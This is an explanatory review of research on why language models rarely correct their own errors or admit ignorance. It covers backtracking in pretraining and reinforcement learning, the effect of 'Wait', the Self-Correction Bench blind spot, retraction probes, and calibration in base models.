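Some developers now select web pages that contain checking and backtracking. A filter in *DESIGNER* (2025) gives a page one point for any backtracking, and its examples include "Wait" and "I made a mistake". This filter doesn't measure the conditional rate either.

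### Changing how much of it the model reads

To test the effect of pretraining text, Gandhi and colleagues sorted OpenWebMath documents into a group that showed the four behaviors and a group that showed almost none. They had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both groups in the same format, with a question, a passage of first-person thinking and an answer. Each rewritten set had 8.3 million tokens, compared with 14.7 billion in OpenWebMath. They then continued pretraining one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on each set and trained both copies with the same reinforcement learning on Countdown.

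The Llama trained on the rich set ended up performing about as well as Qwen and kept using the behaviors throughout. The one trained on the poor set improved little and behaved much like the original. Since the sets had the same size and format, this comparison comes close to testing the hypothesis directly. It also used varied mathematical material rather than solutions to the game.

The rewriting complicates the result, however. According to the paper's main text, it preserved whatever behaviors the source documents had or lacked. But according to the appendix, the researchers explicitly instructed Qwen to include the behaviors in the rewritten thoughts for the rich set, and gave no such instruction for the poor set. Qwen could have turned a page whose author once wrote "let's check" into a page full of false starts, so some of the backtracking that Llama learned from may never have been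 on the web.

Qwen rewrote both sets, so its general skill at maths can't easily explain the difference between them, but its habits of reasoning might. The rewriter was a larger relative of the model that Llama ended up matching, and part of what Llama learned could have been Qwen's way of working through a problem. Rewriting the poor documents with the instruction, and the rich ones without it, would help test this.

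Who wrote the backtracking matters less to the hypothesis than the fact that Llama trained on it. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of text rich in a behavior can change what a model later does, but weaker evidence that developers could get the same effect just by selecting the right web pages. The rewriting probably raised both the overall rate and the conditional rate, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

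*SkillFactory*, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, fine-tunes a model on its own answers instead of a stronger model's. The answers are rearranged to show behaviors such as checking and retrying, and reinforcement learning follows. Applying the same idea to web text could separate the effect of these behaviors from the effect of imitating Qwen.

### What reinforcement learning has to work with

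In both experiments, the model had to show the behaviors before reinforcement learning started. Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning "can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete attempt. If the model never backtracks, it can't be rewarded for an attempt that includes backtracking.

Whether a behavior is rare or absent makes a large practical difference. The Countdown training used four attempts at each of 256 puzzles per step, or 1,024 attempts per step. A behavior that occurs in one attempt in a thousand would appear about once per step, and it could spread if those attempts tended to succeed. A behavior that occurs in one attempt in a million would probably not appear at all in 250 steps.

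Zhao and colleagues studied amplification in models whose entire training history they knew. They pretrained small models on mathematical text mixed with three sets of worked problems. Each set had its own recognizable format. Two were written as code and one in ordinary sentences. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and the models soon settled on one format and largely dropped the others.

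The models did not always settle on the format that was most common at first. One model with 150 million parameters initially gave 62% of its answers in the first code format and 28% in the second, but after reinforcement learning it used the second almost exclusively. The researchers then pretrained another model with twice as much of the first format. Its initial answers had a similar mix, but it settled on the first format during reinforcement learning, and its final accuracy was lower. The pretraining data had evidently changed something that did not show in the model's initial answers. So how often a base model shows a behavior may not be enough to predict how reinforcement learning will change it.

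All three formats were common in the pretraining text, which makes this better evidence about choosing among familiar options than about rare ones.

Reinforcement learning may not change how often a model backtracks if it already does so freely. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) tested a model that already reasoned at length, giving it 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems. The model backtracked 24.2 times per attempt before reinforcement learning and 23.9 times after, although more of the backtracking was then on problems it could solve. Fine-tuning on worked demonstrations instead reduced backtracking to 14.4 times per attempt, even though the answers got longer.

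More backtracking didn't mean better answers. The original model backtracked 31.4 times in failed attempts and 12.9 times in successful ones, presumably because hard problems give the model more reasons to backtrack.

### Recovering after the word "Wait"

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) at the company Essential AI found that models can learn to correct mistakes through pretraining on web text, although Llama's results could give the opposite impression. They studied 40 published checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from OLMo-2, a family of open models. The models had 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and had not undergone any post-training.

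Each checkpoint received a question and a flawed solution, followed by the word "Wait,". The questions came from six test sets covering maths, code, logic and general knowledge. For the maths questions, another language model turned a correct solution into a short program, added an error and translated the program back into prose. For example, it might leave out the first calculation or slightly alter the last one. In a second version of the test, the flawed solution was the checkpoint's own wrong answer.

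Pairing forty checkpoints with six test sets gives 240 combinations. The checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of them, and from at least one of its own errors in 154. Some recoveries came very early in training. One 7-billion-parameter model continued with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8" after training on 198 billion tokens, about a twentieth of its eventual total.

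The two tests were not equally hard, so the gap between 231 and 154 does not show that models are worse at correcting themselves. The researchers kept an own-error question only if every checkpoint of a given model size had got it wrong. The own-error sets were also much smaller. One set of maths questions had 8,223 examples with planted errors, but only 50 with the 32-billion-parameter model's own errors. A model that recovered from 1% of errors in both cases would almost certainly recover at least once in 8,223 examples, but would have only about a 39% chance of doing so in 50. A fair comparison would show the model the same error, once as its own and once as someone else's.

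The researchers also varied the words after the flawed solution. With nothing added, the checkpoints still got some answers right, usually without mentioning the error. With "Wait, I made a mistake", they did far better. The results for "Wait," alone fell in between, and a simple formula described them:

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *A*.

Here *e* is the share of attempts in which the model acknowledges an error. *B* is its accuracy when the prompt announces a mistake, and *A* is its accuracy when nothing is added and it acknowledges no error. For a hypothetical model with *B* at 60%, *A* at 10% and *e* at 30%, accuracy is 25%. This model is fairly good at fixing errors it has acknowledged, but it rarely acknowledges them. In the actual checkpoints, *e* rose during pretraining.

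Models acknowledged their own errors more often as training increased, and their success at correcting them rose less consistently. On one set of maths questions, the correlation with the logarithm of training compute was 0.75 for acknowledging an error and 0.26 for reaching the right answer. The difficulty of these questions may explain part of the difference.

### Why an available behavior seldom appears

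A model can be able to correct an error after "Wait," but rarely write "Wait," unprompted. Suppose every correction starts with a marker such as "Wait,". The probability that a model corrects an error unprompted is then the probability that it writes a marker after the error, multiplied by the probability that a correction follows the marker. If the first is 0.5% and the second is 40%, the model corrects one error in 500. If the prompt supplies the marker by ending with "Wait,", the model corrects two errors in five, with no change to its weights.

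In ordinary text, writers seldom interrupt a solution with "Wait,", but when they do, an objection usually follows. A model trained on this text would learn to write "Wait," rarely and to usually follow it with an objection. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a model recovering well when prompted.

Given a flawed solution, the OLMo-2 checkpoints tended to continue from the error rather than interrupt to correct it. They assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer that followed from the solution than to the right answer that contradicted it. The difference shrank over pretraining and nearly vanished in some checkpoints of the largest model.

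In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the preceding text affects whether a model reconsiders its reasoning when no one supplies a marker such as "wait". They gave 500 competition maths problems to the base version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and it reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6% of its answers, or roughly three. When they inserted reasoning from a related model trained to think at length, cut off just before that model wrote "wait", the base model reconsidered in 18.6% of cases.

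They also found that the base model's activations at punctuation marks followed by reconsideration formed a separate cluster from its activations at the same marks elsewhere. Adding the average difference between such clusters to a model's activations made it reconsider more often and raised accuracy by up to 12%. Since this needs no further training, the model must already have contained much of what reconsidering requires.

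A base model in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) showed a similar gap on programming problems. A keyword count over 511 attempts put its backtracking at 0.00, although it did some checking. Since this was a base model, human raters can't have caused the gap. After ten steps of fine-tuning on long reasoning, words such as "wait" and "actually" began to appear. Ten steps later, the average answer had grown from 765 tokens to 14,600 and accuracy had fallen from 37.5% to 14.8%. Accuracy recovered with further training, but the early checkpoints used the words associated with backtracking well before this helped them solve problems. Keyword counts can also miss backtracking. In one of the rare answers in which Zhu and colleagues' base model reconsidered, it wrote "Reconsider the relationship" as a numbered step and never used "wait".

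The jump from 0.6% to 18.6% has two possible causes. The inserted reasoning led up to a point where another model had found something to reconsider, so it may have contained more reasons for doubt. It was also written in a chatty first person ("Okay, so I need to convert..."), which suggests an author who thinks aloud and changes course. If the expert-author explanation is right, the voice alone should make a difference. Rewriting the same reasoning in the style of a textbook, while keeping every step and mistake, would show how much of the jump is due to the voice.

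## Why chat models correct users' errors more than their own

In *Self-Correction Bench*, independent researcher Ken Tsui showed 14 open chat models the same mistakes, presented either as their own or as the user's. The models, from 2024 and 2025, all answered directly instead of reasoning at length first. They corrected a mistake far more often when it appeared to be the user's.

### One error, two authors

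A chat model reads a conversation as a single text in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. Tsui used these markers to change who appeared to have made an error. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues its own turn, which already contains "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. In Tsui's example, the model ended its turn without correcting its own 3, but replied that the answer is 2 when the 3 was the user's.

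The easiest of the three test sets has 286 trivial questions of this kind. Another has 1,313 primary-school word problems, with a mistake that GPT-4.1 planted in the worked solution. The hardest has 448 more advanced maths problems, with mistakes that a language model had really made. The measure compares how often a model reaches the right answer in the two versions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on its own errors ÷ accuracy on users' errors).

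Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer on 1.9% of the word problems when the error was its own and 65.2% when the error was the user's. Its blind spot is therefore 1 − 0.019/0.652 = 97.1%. A model that did equally well in both versions would have a blind spot of zero.

The average blind spot across the 14 models was 64.5%. Two commercial models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, scored 52.5% and 41.4%. Because the blind spot is a ratio, similar scores can come from very different gaps between the share of users' errors a model corrects and the share of its own. On the hardest set, Llama's blind spot was 88.9%, but it corrected only 18.1% of users' errors, so the gap was 16 percentage points instead of 63.

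The table gives average accuracy for the 14 models. In the bottom three rows, Tsui added a single word after the model's own error.

| | Trivial questions | Word problems | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's error | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's own error | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Own error, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Own error, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Own error, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |

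Models varied widely in how often they corrected their own errors on the trivial questions. Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of its errors, while Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4%, although it can surely answer such simple questions correctly.

The two versions differ in whether the model has to reply, as well as in the apparent author. A model that has just written "The answer is 3." can stop there, whereas a model that receives a message has to write some reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the two differences, and so describes the cause as conversational role rather than authorship. An experiment could separate them by leaving the error in the model's earlier turn and having the user say something neutral, such as "go on".

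### What the fine-tuning data contains

Tsui traces the blind spot to post-training data, citing counts of the correction markers "Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm". In five ordinary fine-tuning sets, including OpenAssistant and UltraFeedback, the median example contains none of these markers and an example at the 95th percentile contains one. In two sets generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 (Mixture-of-Thoughts) and 170 (OpenThoughts3).

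The contrast is large, but it overstates how much more often the reasoning sets show corrections. Tsui counted markers per example, and a reasoning trace can be many times longer than an ordinary answer. The markers also include "But" and "However", which often have nothing to do with mistakes.

More importantly, the count is an overall rate. People who write model answers for fine-tuning try to get them right, so the assistant's turns usually contain few errors. As with Ye and colleagues' clean puzzles, a model trained on these answers gets almost no evidence about what should follow its own mistake. It probably gets more evidence about users' mistakes, since users do write false things and a good reply points them out. If so, an error in fine-tuning data is more likely to be corrected when the user makes it, which would produce the gap that Tsui found. No published figures seem to measure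 this.

Fine-tuning data is unlikely to be the only cause. The OLMo-2 checkpoints in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* had no post-training, yet they also tended to continue from a flawed solution. Tsui tested only chat models, so those results don't show how much of the blind spot existed before fine-tuning.

### What "Wait" does

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. The models could evidently correct most of these errors but rarely started to.

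However, every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that dropped its answer whenever it saw "Wait" would do well. Of the 286 trivial questions, 142 have only two options, such as which of two numbers is larger, so switching answers is enough to get them right. The word problems are harder to get right by simply switching answers, and accuracy there still rose from 18% to 80%. Much of the improvement must therefore come from actually correcting errors, but the benchmark can't measure how many right answers the model would change to wrong ones after seeing "Wait".

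Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot. The clearest comparison comes from the Qwen3 models, which can either answer directly or write out a chain of thought first. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of its own errors when answering directly, 84.3% in thinking mode, and 86.8% when answering directly with "Wait" added. The weights are the same in all three cases, so training had taught the model to correct its own errors but had tied that behavior to the thinking format.

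Tsui also looked for the effect of role in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The average difference in activations between the two versions at the last token of the error gives a direction. Subtracting that direction while Llama processed its own error raised its accuracy on the word problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Role therefore has a causal effect, but even at the strongest setting Llama's accuracy stayed well below the 65.2% it reached on users' errors. At that setting, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn before making its correction, as if it were answering a message, which suggests that starting a new turn is part of what helps.

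"Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction. Tsui concludes that the word works through a separate mechanism, probably an association learned in pretraining between such words and the reconsideration that follows them.

### Fine-tuning on 5,306 traces

If missing examples cause the blind spot, adding some should shrink it. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA for two epochs on 5,306 short reasoning traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, and the average blind spot fell by 76.0%. LoRA had failed to teach correction in the synthetic puzzles, but Llama had already been pretrained on web text.

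| | Own errors corrected | Users' errors corrected | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% → 61.9% | 79.7% → 67.8% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
| Word problems | 1.9% → 36.3% | 65.2% → 55.6% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| Harder maths | 2.0% → 23.2% | 18.1% → 29.5% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

The blind spot is measured relative to accuracy on users' errors, so it can also shrink when that accuracy falls, as it did after fine-tuning on two of the three sets. Had that accuracy stayed the same, the blind spot would have fallen to 22% on the trivial questions and 44% on the word problems. The decline therefore accounts for about a sixth of the reduction on those two sets. On the harder maths, accuracy on users' errors rose, which made the reduction look smaller than it was. Most of the gain is therefore real, but the 8.8% blind spot on the trivial questions makes the model look better than it is, since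 it still misses 38% of its own errors there.

Over 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical subsets, because the 1,024-token limit excluded most of the maths. The model can't have learned much new maths from them, so it probably learned when to reconsider. It may also have learned to write more before settling on an answer. The traces differ from ordinary fine-tuning data in length, tone and corrections, and the headline figure reflects the combined effect of all three.

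DeepSeek's distilled models give a similar result on a larger scale. DeepSeek fine-tuned two Llama models on 600,000 reasoning traces, and their average blind spot is 84.1% smaller than that of the ordinary Llama chat models. The 8-billion-parameter version also corrects more of users' errors on all three sets, so none of its improvement comes from getting worse at correcting users.

### Mistakes the models really made

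The benchmark's errors were not made by the models being tested, and most were on problems those models could solve. Tsui therefore also collected errors that three of the smaller models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

The blind-spot formula can't be applied here because accuracy on own errors is zero by construction, but the result gives context for the 64.5%. Attributing the mistake to the user didn't help with at least 89% of the errors that a model had actually made and left uncorrected. Many of those errors probably occurred because the model didn't know something or couldn't work it out, and changing the speaker doesn't supply the missing knowledge or reasoning.

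Tsui treats the range as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The range may overestimate the effect of role, because a model that once got a question wrong will sometimes get it right by luck on a second try. Asking the same questions again without the wrong answer would show how often this happens. The samples were also small, with 76 to 274 errors each.

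### Answers a model could refute

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, avoided this ambiguity by studying only natural errors that the model had the knowledge to recognize. For example, a model asked to name a politician born in New York City might answer "Hillary Clinton". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model where Clinton was born. If its reply contradicted the original answer, they put that answer back in the model's turn and let it continue, to see whether it would retract the answer.

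The models usually didn't retract such answers. On questions about professions and birthplaces, Llama-3.1-8B retracted 26% of them, Qwen2.5-7B 11% and OLMo-2-7B 13%. On a second set, which asked for the famous child of a little-known parent, the figures were 15%, 3% and 1.5%. Between 77% and 99% of the retractions were of answers that were in fact wrong.

These rates vary widely. Llama-3.1-70B retracted 53%, and rewording the prompt moved the rate between 6% and 47%. This sensitivity to wording is compatible with a shortage of retractions in the training text, since writers also retract more in some settings than in others. But no single percentage can then describe a model's tendency to retract.

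To see how retracted answers differ from the rest, Yang and Jia trained a probe on 2,400 right and wrong answers to unrelated trivia questions. They call its output, which is computed from activations just after an answer, the model's "belief" that the answer is correct. This output predicted poorly whether the model's answers were right, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract them. Right after the model wrote "Hillary Clinton", its activations tended to resemble those that follow a correct answer, even though the model could give her birthplace correctly when asked.

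Pushing the activations toward "incorrect" at the last token of the answer made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and pushing them toward "correct" nearly eliminated retraction. So the signal controls retraction, but pushing it toward "incorrect" doesn't make the models better at identifying wrong answers. With that push, only 52% of Llama's retractions on the birthplace questions concerned wrong answers. About half the answers in the test set were wrong, so Llama was retracting right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. "Wait" could have the same effect, and Tsui's benchmark has no way of detecting it.

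Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after its answer. Llama ended its sentence or its turn right after 74% of the birthplace answers. When pushed toward "incorrect", it almost always continued, adding details such as where the person was born, which can expose the mistake. Adding "is" after the answer to make Llama continue raised its retraction rate on these questions from 26% to 57%. Doing the same on the questions about parents didn't change Llama's rate, and on birthplaces it slightly lowered the rates of Qwen and OLMo-2. Qwen hardly ever stopped right after the answer anyway, so stopping early can't be the general explanation.

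Yang and Jia conclude that models fail to retract wrong answers because they internally take them to be true, not because they register the error and don't mention it. But a second probe in their study, trained on right and wrong answers, told the two apart with 82% accuracy, so the activations carry some information about correctness that the "belief" reading misses. The researchers supplied some of the right answers, however, so this probe may partly have detected which answers the model would have written itself. Using it to choose which answers to push toward "incorrect" still raised Llama's retraction rate to 74%, and 81% of those retractions were justified.

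### What fine-tuning on retractions transfers

Yang and Jia also fine-tuned the models on answers followed by "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer". Llama's retraction rate rose from 26% to 85% on new birthplace questions, and from 15% to 90% on new questions about parents. The original belief probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better after fine-tuning. Training on examples of retraction therefore also changes the belief signal that controls retraction, so missing examples and false belief are not really competing explanations.

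The training transferred less well to other kinds of question. The table shows Llama's results on the birthplace questions after different training.

| Fine-tuned on | Wrong answers retracted | Retractions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 90% |
| Birthplace questions | 85% | 78% |
| General trivia | 52% | 67% |
| Questions about parents | 67% | 52% |

The gain in the bottom row is smaller than it looks. Because the test set is about half right and half wrong, the figures imply that Llama retracted 67% of its wrong answers and about 62% of its right ones. It had learned to reject answers but could barely tell which ones to reject. General trivia worked better, perhaps because it covers more subjects, so the variety of examples may matter as much as their number.

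Learning to retract answers didn't make the model more accurate. The fine-tuned Llama still got only about 8% of birthplace questions right when it answered from scratch, but it took back far more of its wrong answers, which helps readers.

### A proposed theory of growing errors

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) propose a mathematical cause. They treat an error as a small disturbance in a model's activations. A matrix describes how a disturbance at one step changes the activations at the next, and multiplying the matrices for all steps gives its effect over a whole passage. The spectral radius of that product, ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. If the product is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out when ρ is below 1 and can persist or grow when it is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu claim to prove that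 a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

The proof assumes that the user's error is fixed text, while the model's own error is a disturbance arising inside the model. The benchmark doesn't contain this difference, because Tsui inserted both errors as text and changed only the turn markers.

The explanation of why "Wait" works has a worse problem. According to the theory, a marker works if the relative size of the disturbance it causes is greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For any model with a blind spot, this threshold is zero or negative, so every word would work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold "vacuous" in that range. They explain the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, but by their own theorem a model with that value has no blind spot to reduce. Their derivation also shows that the disturbance must be smaller than the threshold, and they then reverse this condition without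 a valid reason.

The paper also presents reinforcement learning as necessary for self-correction, but its argument covers only fine-tuning on error-free examples. Tsui largely achieved self-correction with ordinary fine-tuning on traces that contain corrections. The paper's reported measurements are also inconsistent. It gives an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models, the same as Tsui's figure for 14 models, but its individual figures for the four (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 36%. Errors may well compound as a model writes, but this paper is not good evidence that this causes the blind spot.

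### The expert who is never wrong

None of this explains why a model's activations treat an answer it has just made up as true. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a reason in the essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*. Suppose a document begins with a physics professor calling a method the state of the art in an obscure field. A reader who knows nothing about the field can still infer that the claim is probably true, and that the professor won't call the method obsolete two paragraphs later. Pretraining constantly rewards this inference, because the text comes from people who know things the model doesn't.

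A model still treats earlier text as evidence when it wrote that text itself, even though it invented any detail it hadn't already learned. On this account, post-training makes the problem worse by steering the model toward answers an ideal expert would write. Such an expert would have known the right answer from the start, so the model becomes unlikely to write "whoops, I was wrong."

The argument fits the results well. It implies that models will challenge users, whose messages aren't presumed to be expert, and it gives a reason for the false "belief" that Yang and Jia measured. But nostalgebraist offered no experiment to support it, and its central claim is somewhat vague. A commenter asked whether the claim was that high-quality text rarely contains self-corrections, or specifically that text advertising its author's competence rarely does. On the broader reading, the argument is close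 to the hypothesis about conditional rates, applied to the higher-quality part of the corpus. It adds the prediction that post-training should make a chat model correct itself less than its base model does, even if polished errors were no more common in the fine-tuning data than on the web. Tsui tested only chat models and the OLMo-2 study tested only base models, on different questions, so their results can't settle whether this prediction is right.

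Another commenter pointed to a published chain of thought in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 began to state a fact it had not yet worked out, then went back to work it out. A chain of thought resembles rough notes, and people do change course when writing notes. Yang and Jia give a similar example in which they asked Qwen3-32B for a comics artist born in Los Angeles. In thinking mode, the model suggested Jim Lee, raised the possibility that he was born in California, and then wrote "Wait, no, he was born in Seoul". When answering directly, the same model named Jim Lee and stated that he was born in Los Angeles.

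## Saying "I do not know" in models trained only on text

People seldom write "I do not know" on the public web. If models seldom write it either, the phrase may be too rare in the training text, or the text may not connect it to actual ignorance. Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early 20th century, helps separate these explanations because its writers often claimed not to know things they knew. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model only on Classical Chinese.

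### Real, invented and half-invented history

The model has 318 million parameters and was trained on a corpus of 1.56 billion tokens of histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist scripture, medical texts and poetry, with no post-training. Asked about the internet, it produced something like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing and naval trials. Asked whether a cat could be emperor, it answered yes and then discussed filial piety.

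To test whether the model could tell real history from invented history, Chen and colleagues measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 31 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. They wrote three kinds of prompts, with 92 of each.

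| Kind of event | Example | Average perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Real | The general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented | Emperor Taizong orders the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Half-invented | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination (true) and presents the art of flying (false) | 132.8 |

Invented events had 2.39 times the perplexity of real ones, and half-invented events 4.24 times. Chen and colleagues suggest that a familiar historical figure sets up an expectation that the false detail breaks. Their search of the corpus found the full sentences about real events at most once, so the model had not simply memorized them. But the phrase "Huo Qubing marched out from Longxi" appears 40 times, while the phrase for a campaign against the Arabs never appears. Some of the difference may therefore come from familiar phrases rather than knowledge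 of history.

The signal is also weaker for a single prompt than the averages suggest. Assuming the scores roughly follow bell curves, their spread implies that a randomly chosen invented event would have a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen real one about three times in four. Perplexity also depends heavily on wording. "What is the internet?" had a perplexity of about 4,300 and a similar question about mobile phones only 100, although the model had no information about either. Perplexity therefore partly reflects what the model has learned, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can answer a particular question.

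### "This foolish minister does not know"

Chen and colleagues then sampled 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt and counted phrases of doubt, such as "do not know", "have not heard" and "how could one know". These phrases were less common on unfamiliar questions (3.5%) than on familiar ones (8.3%). The pattern would be reversed if the model expressed more doubt when it knew less. After a prompt in which the envoy Zhang Qian presents the art of flying to the emperor, one continuation began "The emperor was greatly pleased".

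The researchers attribute the reversal to a polite formula. Officials in the corpus often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed, confident answer. The model reproduces the formula when a prompt resembles such an exchange, and unfamiliar questions are less likely to do so. If the model received equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar questions, about 70% of its expressions of doubt would be on the familiar ones, so a reader who took "I do not know" at face value would usually be misled.

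This explanation is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not count how often the formula appears in the corpus or how often a confident answer follows it. They also count "do not know" as a sign of the model's doubt even when the sentence is about a general who did not know that the enemy was near. And the two percentages are averages over seven checkpoints of a single training run, which are too similar to count as independent results. Chen and colleagues accept this and call the reversal suggestive. It is safer to conclude that the model did not express more doubt when it knew less.

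Even this weaker result helps refine the hypothesis. Phrases of ignorance have a high overall rate in the corpus, but if the courtesy explanation is right, they are only loosely connected to actual ignorance. More court dialogues would make the model profess ignorance more often without making it more honest. The corpus lacks a high conditional rate, meaning that its writers do not reliably say so when they don't know something. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reviews earlier work on modern models, which similarly suggests that the confidence they state imitates the language of their training text.

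The conditional rate is also harder to define for ignorance than for error. A mistake is often visible in the text, so a model can learn what tends to follow it. But ignorance depends on what the writer knows, which differs from what the model knows. As the expert-author explanation implies, a model imitating a historian of the Tang dynasty will supply dates and titles as confidently as the historian would, even if it has to make them up. So even if every writer in the corpus were perfectly honest, the model would mostly learn to admit ignorance where those writers were ignorant.

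### English and Japanese models

Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on GPT-2, a family of English models that OpenAI released in 2019, and on Japanese models from the company rinna. GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, and the rinna models on Wikipedia and a web crawl. None had post-training. In the table, the perplexity ratio is the average perplexity for invented events divided by the average for real ones.

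| Model | Parameters | Perplexity ratio | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 318 million | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.09 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 2.47 | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna Small | 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
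| rinna Medium | 336 million | 0.78 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| rinna 1B | 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Larger models distinguished real from invented history more clearly, but the doubt they expressed hardly changed. The two smaller Japanese models did not distinguish them at all. GPT-2 XL gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion. Its answers expressed more doubt on unfamiliar questions, as an honest speaker's would, but the difference could easily be chance.

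Chen and colleagues did not measure the conventions of the training text in any of the three languages, so their claim that these conventions "entirely" determine how often a model expresses doubt goes too far. The samples are also small. The English test used 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese test used five of each, so a rate of 0.7% is a single continuation out of 150. The low Japanese rates fit the idea that hedging is rare in encyclopedias, but a different list of keywords could have changed those rates.

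### What base models do when they run out of answers

Chen and colleagues conclude that models do not learn to say "I do not know" from language modeling alone and need explicit training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The largest model they tested has 1.56 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Results from larger base models are less clear-cut.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied fallback behaviors, their term for what a model does when it lacks the facts it needs. They prompted models with the start of a list that needed more answers than exist, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", when the rings have five. The models usually gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves.

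In Pythia, a family of eight models with the same training data, small models mostly repeated earlier answers, while large ones invented more new ones. The same shift from repeating to inventing occurred over the course of pretraining. When asked for lists about people who don't exist, such as 25 manga by an invented artist, no Pythia model ever abstained. The share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with under a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. The larger models were better at writing plausible lists, which is what pretraining rewards.

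But these prompts make abstention unlikely. A page that begins "The following 25 manga were drawn by" and continues with "1." almost certainly goes on to name 25 manga, and its author presumably knows them, so even a perfect model of web text would rarely say that it had never heard of the artist. When Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from the Olympic-style prompts, the larger Pythia models still invented more answers than the smaller ones.

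They then put three short lists, each followed by a new topic, before the question. Pythia's behavior changed only slightly, but the base versions of Llama 2 and especially Llama 3 often changed topic instead of inventing answers. Larger Llama models still invented a greater share of their answers than smaller ones. This shows that some base models can avoid inventing answers when the preceding text provides an alternative, although changing topic isn't the same as admitting ignorance.

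### Accurate uncertainty in confident sentences

Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about an answer only indirectly. It is better to ask the same question many times and see how much the answers vary. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The model's confidence is the share of samples in the largest group. A model is calibrated if, for example, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

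Base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters were nearly always well calibrated on trivia and maths when they answered in a word or a sentence, and size made little difference. Each prompt included five worked examples, so the behavior was not entirely unprompted. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that Llama 2's base model was well calibrated on individual rewordings of a question.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain how predicting text can lead to calibration. Suppose that a model gives its favorite answer a probability of 70% on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If all other answers count as one group, its average loss per question is

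−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696 nats.

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They then argue, with experimental support but without a full proof, that pretraining makes such adjustments when they are easy to learn. They are easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to give. Base models predicted their answers less well when they reasoned step by step through maths problems, and their calibration was worse.

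A model can be calibrated in this way without expressing any doubt. Suppose 100 web pages discuss a poet's year of birth, and 70 give 1842, 28 give 1843 and two state that nobody knows. A model that fits these pages perfectly will answer 1842 in 70% of samples and answer that the year is unknown in 2%. Its spread of answers reflects the disagreement accurately, but someone who asks once will most likely get a year without any qualification. Density estimation can therefore produce both the internal signal and the lack of expressed doubt that Chen and colleagues observed.

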